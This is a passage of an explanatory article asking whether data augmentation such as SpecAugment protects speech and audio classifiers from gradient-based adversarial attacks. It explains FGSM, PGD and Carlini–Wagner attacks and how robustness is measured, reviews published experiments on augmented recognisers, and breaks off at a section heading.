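# Does data augmentation such as SpecAugment protect audio classifiers against gradient-based adversarial attacks?

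## How SpecAugment and gradient-based attacks work

SpecAugment is a training method for speech and audio models that blanks random blocks of time and frequency in each example, so the model learns to give the right answer from what remains. Park, Chan and colleagues (2019) introduced the method at Google Brain in *SpecAugment* to make speech recognition more accurate. In a gradient-based adversarial attack, an attacker who knows a trained model's weights calculates a small change to the sound, often too quiet for a listener to notice, that makes the model give a wrong answer. Since SpecAugment trains a model to cope with damaged input, one might hope that it also protects against these attacks. That protection would take almost no extra computation.

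### From sound to spectrogram

A digital recording, or waveform, is a list of air-pressure readings called samples. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, ten seconds of sound make a list of 160,000 numbers. Many models take as input a log-mel spectrogram instead of the waveform. This is a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. To produce it, a front end cuts the waveform into short frames and computes how much energy each frame holds at each frequency. It then adds up the energies within a few dozen bands spaced along the mel scale, which resolves low pitches more finely than high ones, roughly as human hearing does. Finally, it takes the logarithm of each band's energy, which compresses the gap between loud and quiet. Park and colleagues used 80 bands; Wang, Rohdin and colleagues, in *Investigation of SpecAugment for Deep Speaker Embedding Learning*,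 used 40 to recognise speakers.

A classifier turns this grid into one score per class, for instance one per speaker. Wang and colleagues tested two common designs. Their one-dimensional network slides along the time axis and processes all 40 bands of a frame together, while their two-dimensional network slides along both axes, as if the spectrogram were a photograph. Both then pool their results over the whole clip to produce a single prediction.

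A speech recogniser has to produce a sentence, which complicates both training and attack. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks DeepSpeech, which splits the sound into 50 frames a second and outputs a probability for every character at every frame. A decoder merges repeated letters and drops blanks, so many frame-by-frame sequences produce the same text, and the probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that produce it. The CTC (connectionist temporal classification) loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, so it is low when the network gives the desired phrase a high probability. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the sound instead.

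### What SpecAugment does to a training example

SpecAugment applies three operations to the log-mel spectrogram. Time warping picks a random point on the time axis and shifts it left or right by up to W steps, stretching the speech on one side and compressing it on the other. Frequency masking draws a width f uniformly between 0 and F, picks a random starting band, and blanks f consecutive bands for the entire clip. Time masking draws a length t uniformly between 0 and T and blanks t consecutive time steps across all bands. No time mask can cover more than a fraction p of the clip. Park and colleagues normalise each spectrogram to a mean of zero and set blanked cells to zero, so those cells hold the average value, not silence.

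The SpecAugment paper gives four settings, called policies. Two are for LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and two are for Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. The last column below is calculated for a ten-second clip, assuming 10 milliseconds per time step, which is common in speech recognition.

| Policy | W | Frequency masks | Time masks | p | Most of the grid that can go blank |
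|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech basic | 80 | 1, up to 27 bands | 1, up to 100 steps | 1.0 | 40% |
| LibriSpeech double | 80 | 2, up to 27 bands each | 2, up to 100 steps each | 1.0 | 74% |
| Switchboard mild | 40 | 2, up to 15 bands each | 2, up to 70 steps each | 0.2 | 46% |
| Switchboard strong | 40 | 2, up to 27 bands each | 2, up to 70 steps each | 0.2 | 72% |

The LibriSpeech double policy applies two time masks and two frequency masks. The clip has 1,000 time steps and 80 frequency bands, or 80,000 cells. If all the masks are at full width and none overlap, the time masks remove 200 steps, or two seconds of speech, and the frequency masks remove 54 bands. This leaves 26 bands over 800 steps, or 20,800 cells, so the policy can blank at most 74% of the grid. Because the widths are random and the masks may overlap, an average draw blanks a little over a third.

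Masks of fixed length cover a smaller share of longer recordings, so the same two time masks could cover at most a tenth of a twenty-second clip. *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019), a follow-up by the method's inventors, therefore made time masking depend on the clip's length, with a cap of 20 masks.

Park and colleagues wanted features that survive distortions in time and the loss of some frequencies or short stretches of speech. Their aims did not include defending against attacks. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken, on recordings not used in training. On the harder of LibriSpeech's two test sets, the error rate of their best network without a separate language model fell from 12.5% to 6.8% with SpecAugment. The networks had been overfitting, but with SpecAugment they underfitted even the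 unaltered training set, so larger networks and longer training began to improve results.

The masks account for most of the gain. In a smaller network with an error rate of 10.0% on that test set, removing the frequency mask raised the rate to 11.0% and removing the time mask raised it to 10.9%, while removing time warping raised it only to 10.1%. Since warping also takes the most computation, many users leave it out, as *MultiMed-ST* (2025) did for medical speech translation and as Wang and colleagues did. Even for ordinary accuracy, the benefit depends on the model. On Cantonese telephone speech, masking cut the equal error rate (the error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) of Wang and colleagues' two-dimensional network from 4.26% to 3.97%, but that of their one-dimensional network only from 5.81% to 5.77%.

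SpecAugment is applied only during training. The finished model receives whole spectrograms, so an attacker doesn't have to deal with random masks. Any protection has to come from the trained weights.

Other kinds of training-time augmentation work in the same way, and several appear in the experiments on attacks:

- Noise augmentation adds background sound to the clip. Qi, Chen and colleagues, in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, did so at levels ranging from as loud as the speech to barely audible.
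- Speed augmentation resamples the clip so that it plays slightly faster or slower, by 5% either way in the work of Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*.
- Reverberation augmentation adds the echoes of a real or simulated room.
- Mixing augmentation blends two clips and usually blends their labels in the same proportion, whereas the other methods keep the label as it was.

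### How an attacker computes the change

The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of small numbers, to the original waveform x, aiming for x + δ to sound like x but produce a different output. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each input value. This is a strong assumption, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defend it as realistic because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute and attack that, and the resulting perturbation often works on the original model too.

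An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, so success rates for the two are not comparable. For speech recognition, Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks mostly uninteresting because one misspelt word is of little use to an attacker. One exception appears in *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which describes audio puzzles meant to block automated transcription, where any wrong transcript is enough.

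The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here L is the loss, θ is the model's weights and y is the correct label. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each sample of the waveform would increase the loss. FGSM moves every sample by the full allowance ε in the direction that increases the loss. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen output and reverses the sign, so that the loss for that output falls.

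Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights have average size m. Shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This total grows with n even though ε stays small, and a ten-second waveform sampled at 16 kHz has 160,000 values. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions to the sum cancel.

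Real networks are not linear, and the best direction changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is α. If a sample has changed by more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. This limits the L∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single value. Other attacks limit the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), an image study, used 20 steps of a quarter of ε each. Four of these steps are enough to get from the original input to the edge of the permitted region, and the rest let the attack change direction along the edge.

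Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on image classifiers from up to 100,000 random starting points around a single picture. The loss levelled off quickly, and the final values were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They based a defence on this conjecture, adversarial training, which trains the model on PGD examples computed against it.

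PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage. The Carlini–Wagner attack turns this around and looks for the smallest change that does the job. In its original form for images it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

where f is zero or less exactly when the model outputs the target, and positive otherwise. The version of f that they adopted compares the target's raw score with that of its strongest rival. The constant c sets the exchange rate between a small change and a successful one. If c is too small, the attack rarely works. If it is too large, the attack works but perturbs more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner search for a good value by repeated halving, with thousands of gradient steps for each candidate.

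Their audio version minimises the squared L2 norm of δ plus c times the CTC loss for the target phrase, and also caps the perturbation's loudness. Each time the attack succeeds, they lower the cap and continue until they can find no quieter solution. They ran up to 5,000 iterations per example. On 100 clips with ten target phrases each, every attempt succeeded when the files were fed straight into the recogniser. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) notes that the same method failed entirely when the sound had to travel through the air.

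One might expect the spectrogram to get in the way, because the attacker must deliver a waveform and the network reads a grid. It does not, because each stage of the front end is an ordinary differentiable function: the frequency analysis and the summing into bands are simple arithmetic, and the logarithm has a well-defined slope wherever there is energy. If S(x) is the spectrogram of x, the chain rule gives

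$$\nabla_x L = J_S(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_S L$$

The last factor measures how sensitive the loss is to each cell of the grid, and the matrix J measures how sensitive each cell is to each sample of the waveform. Software routinely multiplies the two. Earlier researchers had found this step difficult, but Carlini and Wagner wrote the front end in differentiable form and optimised all the samples of a clip at once. Training with SpecAugment doesn't change the front end, so the gradient reaches the waveform by the same path as in any other model.

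### Three measures of resistance

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker gets the desired output within a fixed perturbation budget ε. For untargeted attacks, many authors instead report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model labels 90% of clean clips correctly but only 30% of attacked ones, the attack has reduced the number of correct labels by two thirds. Speech recognition needs a stricter definition of success. Carlini and Wagner, like Pizzi and colleagues, count a targeted attack as successful only if the transcript matches the target exactly, so one wrong letter makes it a failure. A success rate means little without the perturbation budget and the number of iterations, which Pizzi and colleagues capped at 3,000.

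When an attack succeeds every time, the success rate cannot tell one model from another, and researchers turn to the size of the smallest successful perturbation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) took this course after its attacks had beaten all eleven image networks under test. In audio the usual unit is the decibel. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the clip with the power of the perturbation:

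$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_k x_k^2}{\sum_k \delta_k^2}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the perturbation has a hundredth of the clip's power and a tenth of its typical (root-mean-square) amplitude. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.01 produces this ratio on a clip whose typical amplitude is 0.1. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation, so the defender wants a lower ratio, which means the attacker had to add more noise.

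Papers apply the decibel scale differently. Carlini and Wagner compare only the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the clip, and report the result as a negative number. Their average is −31 decibels, so the perturbation's peak is about one thirty-fifth of the clip's. They liken this to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. Pizzi and colleagues reverse the sign and add a segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which averages the decibel values of short frames. This ratio matches hearing more closely because noise is easier to notice in a pause than under a loud vowel.

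Any such figure is only an upper limit on the distortion an attacker needs, since a better attack may succeed with less. On DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner reduced the mean distortion from −31 to −38 decibels by refining the loss function, without changing the recogniser. However, the quieter examples work reliably only against the simplest decoding method.

Steps to first success is the number of gradient iterations before the attack first works. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) calls this the "first hit" and distinguishes it from the "best hit", the iteration that yields the best successful example. The distinction matters in a Carlini–Wagner attack because the attack keeps making the perturbation quieter long after the first hit. Durgule counts the PGD steps until an image classifier misclassifies an image, and includes only images that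 the classifier initially labelled correctly. The count measures the attacker's work and depends on both the step size and the model. It can rise while the success rate and the loudness of the perturbation stay the same, because an attacker who needs more steps can usually take them.

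## Why an attack can need more steps and still succeed

SpecAugment and adversarial training both train a model on altered audio, but SpecAugment chooses the alterations at random, while adversarial training searches for the one that most increases the model's error. A model trained with SpecAugment can therefore do well on masked clips and still misclassify a clip that an attacker has changed very slightly. This difference also explains how augmentation might make an attack take more steps without preventing it.

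### Average loss and worst loss

Training with masks minimises an average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[L(\theta, m(x), y)\big]$$

The outer average runs over the training clips and their labels. The inner one runs over random draws of masks, with m(x) standing for clip x after a draw has blanked parts of its spectrogram. Adversarial training puts a maximum where the inner average was:

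$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

*Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) defines two error rates. The ordinary rate is the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. The worst-case rate is the probability that it gets at least one point within distance ε of that input wrong. Since the input itself lies within that distance, the worst-case rate can never be lower than the ordinary one, but a low ordinary rate does not guarantee a low worst-case rate.

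Randomly masked copies don't set a ceiling either, partly because they differ from the inputs an attack produces. A mask changes some cells of the spectrogram drastically and leaves the others alone, whereas an L∞ attack changes every sample of the waveform slightly. A model that resists one kind of change may not resist another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model robust to perturbations spread across its input might be much weaker against perturbations concentrated in a few places.

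Averages also hide rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker follows the gradient towards the failure instead of testing at random.

A small linear model shows how much the two error rates can differ. The numbers in this and later examples are invented. The model has 10,000 inputs and gives each a weight of 0.01, so the ℓ1 norm of its weight vector (the sum of the absolute weights) is 100. A positive score means the model chooses the correct class. If every input equals 0.001, the score is 0.10.

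Masking 74% of the inputs, the most that SpecAugment's LibriSpeech double policy can remove from a ten-second clip, lowers the score to 0.026, which still gives the correct classification. No mask can cause an error if it leaves at least one input unmasked. But subtracting 0.002 from every input lowers the score to −0.10, which gives the wrong classification. On examples like this one, the error rate is 0% under random masks and 100% under the worst perturbation of size 0.002.

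Training on random noise of the same size doesn't prepare the model for the attack any better, because the noise's effects on the score mostly cancel out. Such noise typically changes this model's score by only 0.002, while the attack changes it by 0.20.

Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, turn this cancellation into a theorem. They ask how many noisy copies of the training data would force every linear classifier that fits them to keep some distance, or margin, from the original points. In d dimensions, any augmentation strategy needs at least d + 1 added points to guarantee a margin above zero. If N copies carry random noise of length r, then with probability 1 − η the guaranteed margin is at most

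$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N + 2\ln(1/\eta)}{d}}$$

For a ten-second waveform of 160,000 samples, a million noisy copies and η = 0.01, this is about 1.5% of r. To guarantee a margin close to r, the number of copies must grow exponentially with the dimension.

The theorem concerns the worst classifier that fits the data, and real training may find a better one. Rajput and colleagues also show that a manageable number of copies is enough if the noise is much larger than the margin it is meant to secure, though too much noise mixes the classes together. With the dimension and number of copies just used, the noise would have to be up to roughly a hundred times larger than the margin. Their results cover added noise, not blanked blocks, so for SpecAugment they are only a warning about what random sampling tends to miss.

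### Counting steps in a linear model

The same model's weights have an ℓ1 norm of 100, so a sign step that moves every input by 0.0002 lowers the score by 0.02. Suppose different training runs leave the correct class ahead by 0.10, 0.18 or 0.22, with the ℓ1 norm unchanged. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.002, and a score of zero counts as an error.

| Margin in the score | Smallest L∞ change that causes an error | Steps of 0.0002 | Steps of 0.0004 | Attack with ε = 0.002 |
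|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0010 | 5 | 3 | succeeds |
| 0.18 | 0.0018 | 9 | 5 | succeeds |
| 0.22 | 0.0022 | budget runs out after 10 | budget runs out after 5 | fails |

Raising the margin from 0.10 to 0.18 makes the attack take 80% more steps, but it still succeeds because the perturbation budget allows it to remove up to 0.20. If the margin rises to 0.22, the attack fails. Using the whole budget still leaves the correct class ahead by 0.02, no matter how many steps the attacker takes.

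Doubling the step size reduces the number of steps needed from 5 to 3 for one model and from 9 to 5 for the other. With a step size of 0.002, the attack would succeed against both models in one step, so their step counts would be the same. Carlini and colleagues state that, in general, the number of iterations an attack needs is roughly inversely proportional to the step size and proportional to the distortion allowed. The PGD variants in AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), automatically adjust the step size and every other setting except the number of iterations.

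The extra margin can still help. With a budget of 0.0015, the attack would beat the model with a margin of 0.10 but fail against the one with 0.18. Whether a larger margin raises robust accuracy therefore depends on the budget ε that the experimenter chooses. This is why Scionis and colleagues want researchers to report robust accuracy across a range of budgets. When they varied the budget for image models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, 17 defences moved at least five places in the L2 ranking.

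A cap on iterations can make a defence look effective when it has only slowed the attack. Suppose an experimenter stops every attack after seven steps of 0.0002. The attack beats the first model in five steps but would need nine against the second. The experiment would show a lower success rate against the second model, apparently at ε = 0.002, although seven such steps can't move any input by more than 0.0014. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) raises the same concern about comparisons that give attacks unequal amounts of computation. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether more attacks succeed.

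### Does masking spread the risk?

The best reason to expect SpecAugment to protect a classifier is that it should teach the model to use more of the signal. Speech holds many clues to the same answer, spread over time and frequency. A model that relies on one frequency band will fail whenever a mask covers that band, so training should push it to use several. An attacker would then have to corrupt many clues.

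A second illustration uses four features that always have the same value on clean sound, say 1. One linear model has weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and another has (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Both models give every clean clip a score of 1.

The attacker can bring the first model's score to zero by lowering one feature by 1, but must lower all four features by 1 to do the same to the second. This raises the L2 size of the change from 1 to √4 = 2, so the perturbation must be 6 decibels louder. The L∞ size stays at 1, so the second model is no harder to attack if the only limit is on how much each value can change.

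For a linear model, the L2 distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights, and the L∞ distance is the score divided by their L1 norm. In this example, spreading weight over identical features halves the L2 norm but leaves the L1 norm at 1. Masking could therefore force the attacker to accept a lower signal-to-noise ratio without improving robust accuracy under an L∞ budget.

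Would training with masks actually move the weights in that direction? Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, analysed a close relative. Dropout sets each input feature to zero with probability q, independently of the others, and scales up the survivors so that the average stays the same. For linear regression, averaging the loss over all these random deletions is the same as training on clean data with an added penalty:

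$$R(w) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2$$

Here w_j is the weight on feature j, and x_ij is the value of that feature in training example i. Identical features have identical inner sums, so the penalty depends only on the sum of squared weights, which is 1 for the concentrated model and ¼ for the spread one. Dropout therefore favours the spread weights because it shrinks the ℓ2 norm, which determines L2 distance. The penalty does not act directly on the ℓ1 norm.

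The argument is weaker for SpecAugment than for dropout because SpecAugment masks neighbouring cells together. If the four features are always masked together, both models lose all of them at once, and training favours neither. SpecAugment should therefore encourage a model to spread its reliance across distant frequency bands and moments, but not within a block.

Any protection is weaker still when the attacker can alter the waveform. The example assumes that each feature can change independently, but neighbouring mel bands overlap, as do successive frames, so one change to the sound can lower several features together. If all four features were copies of a single quantity in the waveform, the two models would be equally easy to attack under any norm.

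For logistic regression, a basic two-class classifier, Wager and colleagues derive an approximate dropout penalty in which each term has a factor that linear regression lacks, p(1 − p). Here p is the predicted probability, so the factor shrinks as the model grows more confident. Dropout also puts almost no penalty on a large weight if its feature is usually zero and supports a confident prediction when it appears. In their simulation, 50 useful features were each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones were always active. On test examples where some useful features were active, dropout reached 73% accuracy, against 66% for an ordinary penalty on squared weights.

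A large weight on a rarely active feature can help accuracy, but an attacker can exploit it by switching the feature on. So random deletion doesn't always make even a simple classifier spread its reliance across features. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) argues that treating dropout as a penalty on the original loss is ill-founded in general. For a deep audio network, the penalty formula is at most a guide to what masking might do.

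### When the gradient misleads

In the linear model, more steps always mean a more distant boundary. With a neural network, an attack can need more steps even when the boundary is no farther away. For example, multiplying the weights of a two-class model with the usual logarithmic loss by ten changes neither its decisions nor any distance to the boundary, but a score of 1 becomes 10 and the loss gradient at that point shrinks nearly 600-fold. An attacker who moves in proportion to the gradient now moves much more slowly, while one who uses only its sign moves at the same speed as before, unless the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. An attacker can also avoid the problem by working on the raw scores, as Carlini and Wagner did in their image attack.

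Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences in which the gradient fails the attacker although harmful perturbations still exist. They describe three ways in which a defence can cause this:

- It contains an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding, so the gradient is missing or wrong. They call these shattered gradients.
- It makes random choices when it classifies an input, so a gradient computed for one choice doesn't fit the next.
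- It feeds its output back through the network many times, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes along the way.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer. Its inventors' attack left accuracy at 50% with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues classified each image with the true encoding but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of it, and accuracy fell to 1% at about half that budget. Such substitute gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more iterations to succeed.

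SpecAugment has none of these three causes built in. The finished model contains no extra rounding, randomness or depth. Training can still produce unhelpful gradients by accident, as when a model becomes extremely confident, so a rise in the step count needs checking. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is stuck.
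- Black-box attacks, which don't use the model's weights, do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs. It should always succeed, if only by turning the input into an example of another class.
- Random search finds a harmful perturbation where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

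A high step count doesn't by itself show that the gradient has become less useful to the attacker, because a real gain in margin also produces one. The smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification distinguishes the two cases. It grows if the decision boundary has moved farther away, but if only the gradient has got worse, another attack will still find the old, small perturbation. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend trying attacks that use no gradients, and attacks computed on a similar undefended model and then transferred to the defended one. They also advise comparing the results input by input, since an average can hide clips on which the gradient attack fails and a cruder one works.

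A defence can pass all five checks and still be weaker than it appears. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines an image defence that passes them all. It combines adversarial training with random noise added to the network's weights during classification. Against PGD with ten steps, the noise raised robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at every step, which takes 25 times the computation, robust accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

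The two effects can also occur together. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) says it is nontrivial to distinguish a real gain in accuracy under attack from a mere increase in the difficulty of the attack. If a model does very well against white-box attacks but only fairly well against black-box ones, the paper interprets this as a mixture of both. An augmented audio model could likewise have a slightly larger margin and a slightly less useful gradient, and a step count alone would not separate the two effects.

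### Is computing cost a form of protection?

Some audio researchers treat the extra steps as a benefit in themselves. In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) trained networks to recognise sounds such as dog barks and sirens, then ran six attacks on the spectrograms. They argue that gradient computations add to the attacker's work, so choosing spectrogram settings that require more of them can protect a classifier "to some extent". They also report that attacks fooled models trained without augmentation at similar rates but with fewer computations.

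Their own results show that requiring more computation did little to stop the attacks. On ESC-10, which has 400 recordings, an iterative version of FGSM needed an average of 65 gradient computations per batch against a model trained on MFCCs, a compact summary of the spectrum. It needed 612, about nine times as many, against a model trained on wavelet spectrograms, which show how a sound's frequencies change over time. Yet the attack score, where 1 is complete success, fell only from 0.971 to 0.931. On the larger UrbanSound8K collection, the Carlini–Wagner attack went from 2,791 computations to 4,684, and its score fell from 0.971 to 0.932. These small declines may reflect a real difference between the models, but both attacks still scored above 0.9.

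Athalye and colleagues write that if two defences are equally robust but an attack takes one second on the first and ten on the second, robustness "has not increased". They consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations. Carlini and colleagues make the same point a little more cautiously, writing that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. They want defenders to assume that an attacker will run the best attack for as long as it takes.

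That assumption is reasonable for a white-box attacker working in advance, who has the model, runs it on their own hardware and can replay the finished clip as often as they like. Suppose the hardware computes 50 batch gradients a second. The extra 1,893 computations on UrbanSound8K then take 38 seconds for a batch of 100 clips, or about 0.4 seconds a clip. A fast enough processor would cancel the increase. Cryptography also relies on computing time, but there the defender can make an attack take longer than any attacker could wait, not just several times longer than before.

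Extra steps do matter in the few threat models where something outside the classifier limits the attacker. Someone who has to alter speech while a person is talking may have only a fraction of a second to compute each change, which may be enough time for five steps but not nine. An attacker who needs a new perturbation for each of millions of clips has to run the extra steps every time, and the added computing cost may make a scheme with a thin profit no longer worthwhile.

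Extra attempts matter most clearly when the attacker doesn't have the weights and has to learn about the model by sending it sounds. Each attempt then passes through the owner's server, where the owner can count it, charge for it or block the account. Black-box attacks often take far more attempts than white-box ones, and Carlini and colleagues say that more than 100,000 queries is not unusual. A tenfold increase could defeat a real attacker in this setting. But the number of gradient steps doesn't measure this protection. A model whose gradient is hard to use may be no harder to attack by queries, and an attacker who prepares the perturbation on a substitute model may need very few queries. A defender who wants to claim this protection has to count queries under the limits that the service enforces.

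## Speech recognisers trained with and without augmentation

The most direct way to test whether augmentation protects a speech recogniser is to train the same network several times, changing only the augmentation, and attack every copy in the same way. Pizzi and colleagues did this with four recognisers. They suspected that a model trained to cope with everyday noise might also resist adversarial noise, which would give developers some of the benefit of adversarial training without having to compute attacks during training. With augmentation, the attacker usually needed a slightly louder perturbation, but the attack still succeeded on at least 96% of clips against three of the four recognisers.

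### Twelve models and one attack

The recognisers come from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit:

- Wav2vec builds on a large pre-trained network of the same name, which had already learned general features of speech from other recordings. It spells out its transcript in characters.
- Seq2seq 1 learned to process sound from scratch. It writes the transcript piece by piece from a list of 5,000 word fragments, with help from a pre-trained language model that favours likely word sequences.
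- Seq2seq 2 has a similar design but only 1,000 word fragments and a different language model.
- Transformer uses the network design of that name for both the sound and the language.

Pizzi and colleagues trained each recogniser on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: without augmentation, with speed changes of 5% either way, and with a "full mix" of speed changes, background sound and reverberation. The background sound came from 843 recordings of music, speech and noise, mixed in at random levels, and the reverberation affected 10% of the files.

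They then ran a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack on 300 clips per model, or 3,600 in all, with at most 3,000 iterations per clip. In this version, the constant c multiplies the size of the perturbation instead of the loss. It starts small, so that the attack first optimises mainly for reaching the target, and rises afterwards to make the perturbation quieter.

The table gives the main results. The error rate in noise comes from a separate test with ordinary background sound and no attacker. The last two columns measure how quiet the perturbation is, so lower numbers are better for the defender. The peak ratio compares the loudest point of the clip with that of the perturbation.

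| Recogniser | Training | Word error rate in noise | Attack success | Steps to first success | Peak ratio (dB) | Segmental SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec | none | 5.39% | 100.0% | 155 | 35.41 | 18.54 |
| Wav2vec | speed | 5.06% | 99.6% | 343 | 29.59 | 14.08 |
| Wav2vec | full mix | 5.12% | 100.0% | 158 | 35.40 | 18.28 |
| Seq2seq 1 | none | 19.52% | 88.3% | 454 | 27.21 | 9.34 |
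| Seq2seq 1 | speed | 20.02% | 86.0% | 323 | 27.46 | 9.47 |
| Seq2seq 1 | full mix | 11.51% | 74.0% | 479 | 23.92 | 6.69 |
| Seq2seq 2 | none | 21.08% | 98.3% | 107 | 41.99 | 19.37 |
| Seq2seq 2 | speed | 20.02% | 99.6% | 113 | 41.13 | 18.84 |
| Seq2seq 2 | full mix | 14.35% | 96.0% | 186 | 37.65 | 15.93 |
| Transformer | none | 19.91% | 100.0% | 19 | 56.26 | 28.89 |
| Transformer | speed | 19.47% | 100.0% | 18 | 54.52 | 27.23 |
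| Transformer | full mix | 18.85% | 100.0% | 20 | 54.90 | 27.59 |

Wav2vec is the clearest example of augmentation slowing an attack without stopping it. When wav2vec was trained with speed changes, the attack needed 343 steps instead of 155, and the perturbation's peak roughly doubled, from about 1/59 of the clip's peak to 1/30. The model still transcribed 299 of the 300 clips as the attacker's exact target sentence.

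The effect also disappeared under the full mix, which includes the same speed changes. The attack on that model needed 158 steps and a perturbation no louder than the one that fooled the unaugmented model. Separately trained copies of a network differ by chance, and the copy trained with speed changes alone may have happened to be harder to attack. Noise and reverberation could also undo the benefit of speed changes, but chance is the simpler explanation.

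The study can't rule that out, since it reports only one model for each combination of recogniser and training regime. Pizzi and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov significance test to check whether two sets of results could have come from the same distribution. Because the test's samples are the attacked clips, it can show that two particular models differ, but showing that augmentation caused the difference takes repeated training runs.

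Seq2seq 1 is the only recogniser on which the attack success rate fell substantially. The full mix raised the number of failed attacks from 35 to 78 out of 300, far more than the choice of clips could plausibly explain. Speed changes alone helped little, with 42 failures, and the successful attacks came sooner than against the unaugmented model. On Seq2seq 2, the full mix raised the step count from 107 to 186 and made the perturbation's peak about 65% larger. Failures rose only from 5 to 12, which could be due to chance.

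Both training regimes left the transformer with almost no protection. Every attack succeeded, typically within 20 steps, with a perturbation whose peak amplitude was less than 1/500 of the clip's. Augmentation raised that peak by about a fifth, but the perturbation was still so quiet that the increase would not hinder an attacker.

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that models trained with the full mix are more robust "across the board" and that speed changes alone help less. They recommend noise augmentation as standard in training. The table supports a weaker claim. Of the eight augmented models, four had a lower attack success rate than their unaugmented counterpart (one of them by a single clip), three had the same rate and one had a higher rate. Speed changes alone also did much better than the full mix on wav2vec, so the full mix isn't consistently the more robust of the two.

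The evidence on loudness is more favourable. Seven of the eight augmented models required a louder perturbation by both measures, although the difference was negligible for wav2vec with the full mix. Pizzi and colleagues are also right that augmentation never made a model much easier to attack. Their recommendation is therefore reasonable for developers who want better recognition in noise anyway, but it would be a mistake to count on augmentation as a defence.

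The choice of recogniser affected robustness far more than augmentation did. Without augmentation, the attack needed 24 times as many steps against Seq2seq 1 as against the transformer, while the largest increase in steps from augmentation was a little over twofold. Even the two sequence-to-sequence models differed by ten percentage points in attack success when trained without augmentation.

### What became of the failed attacks

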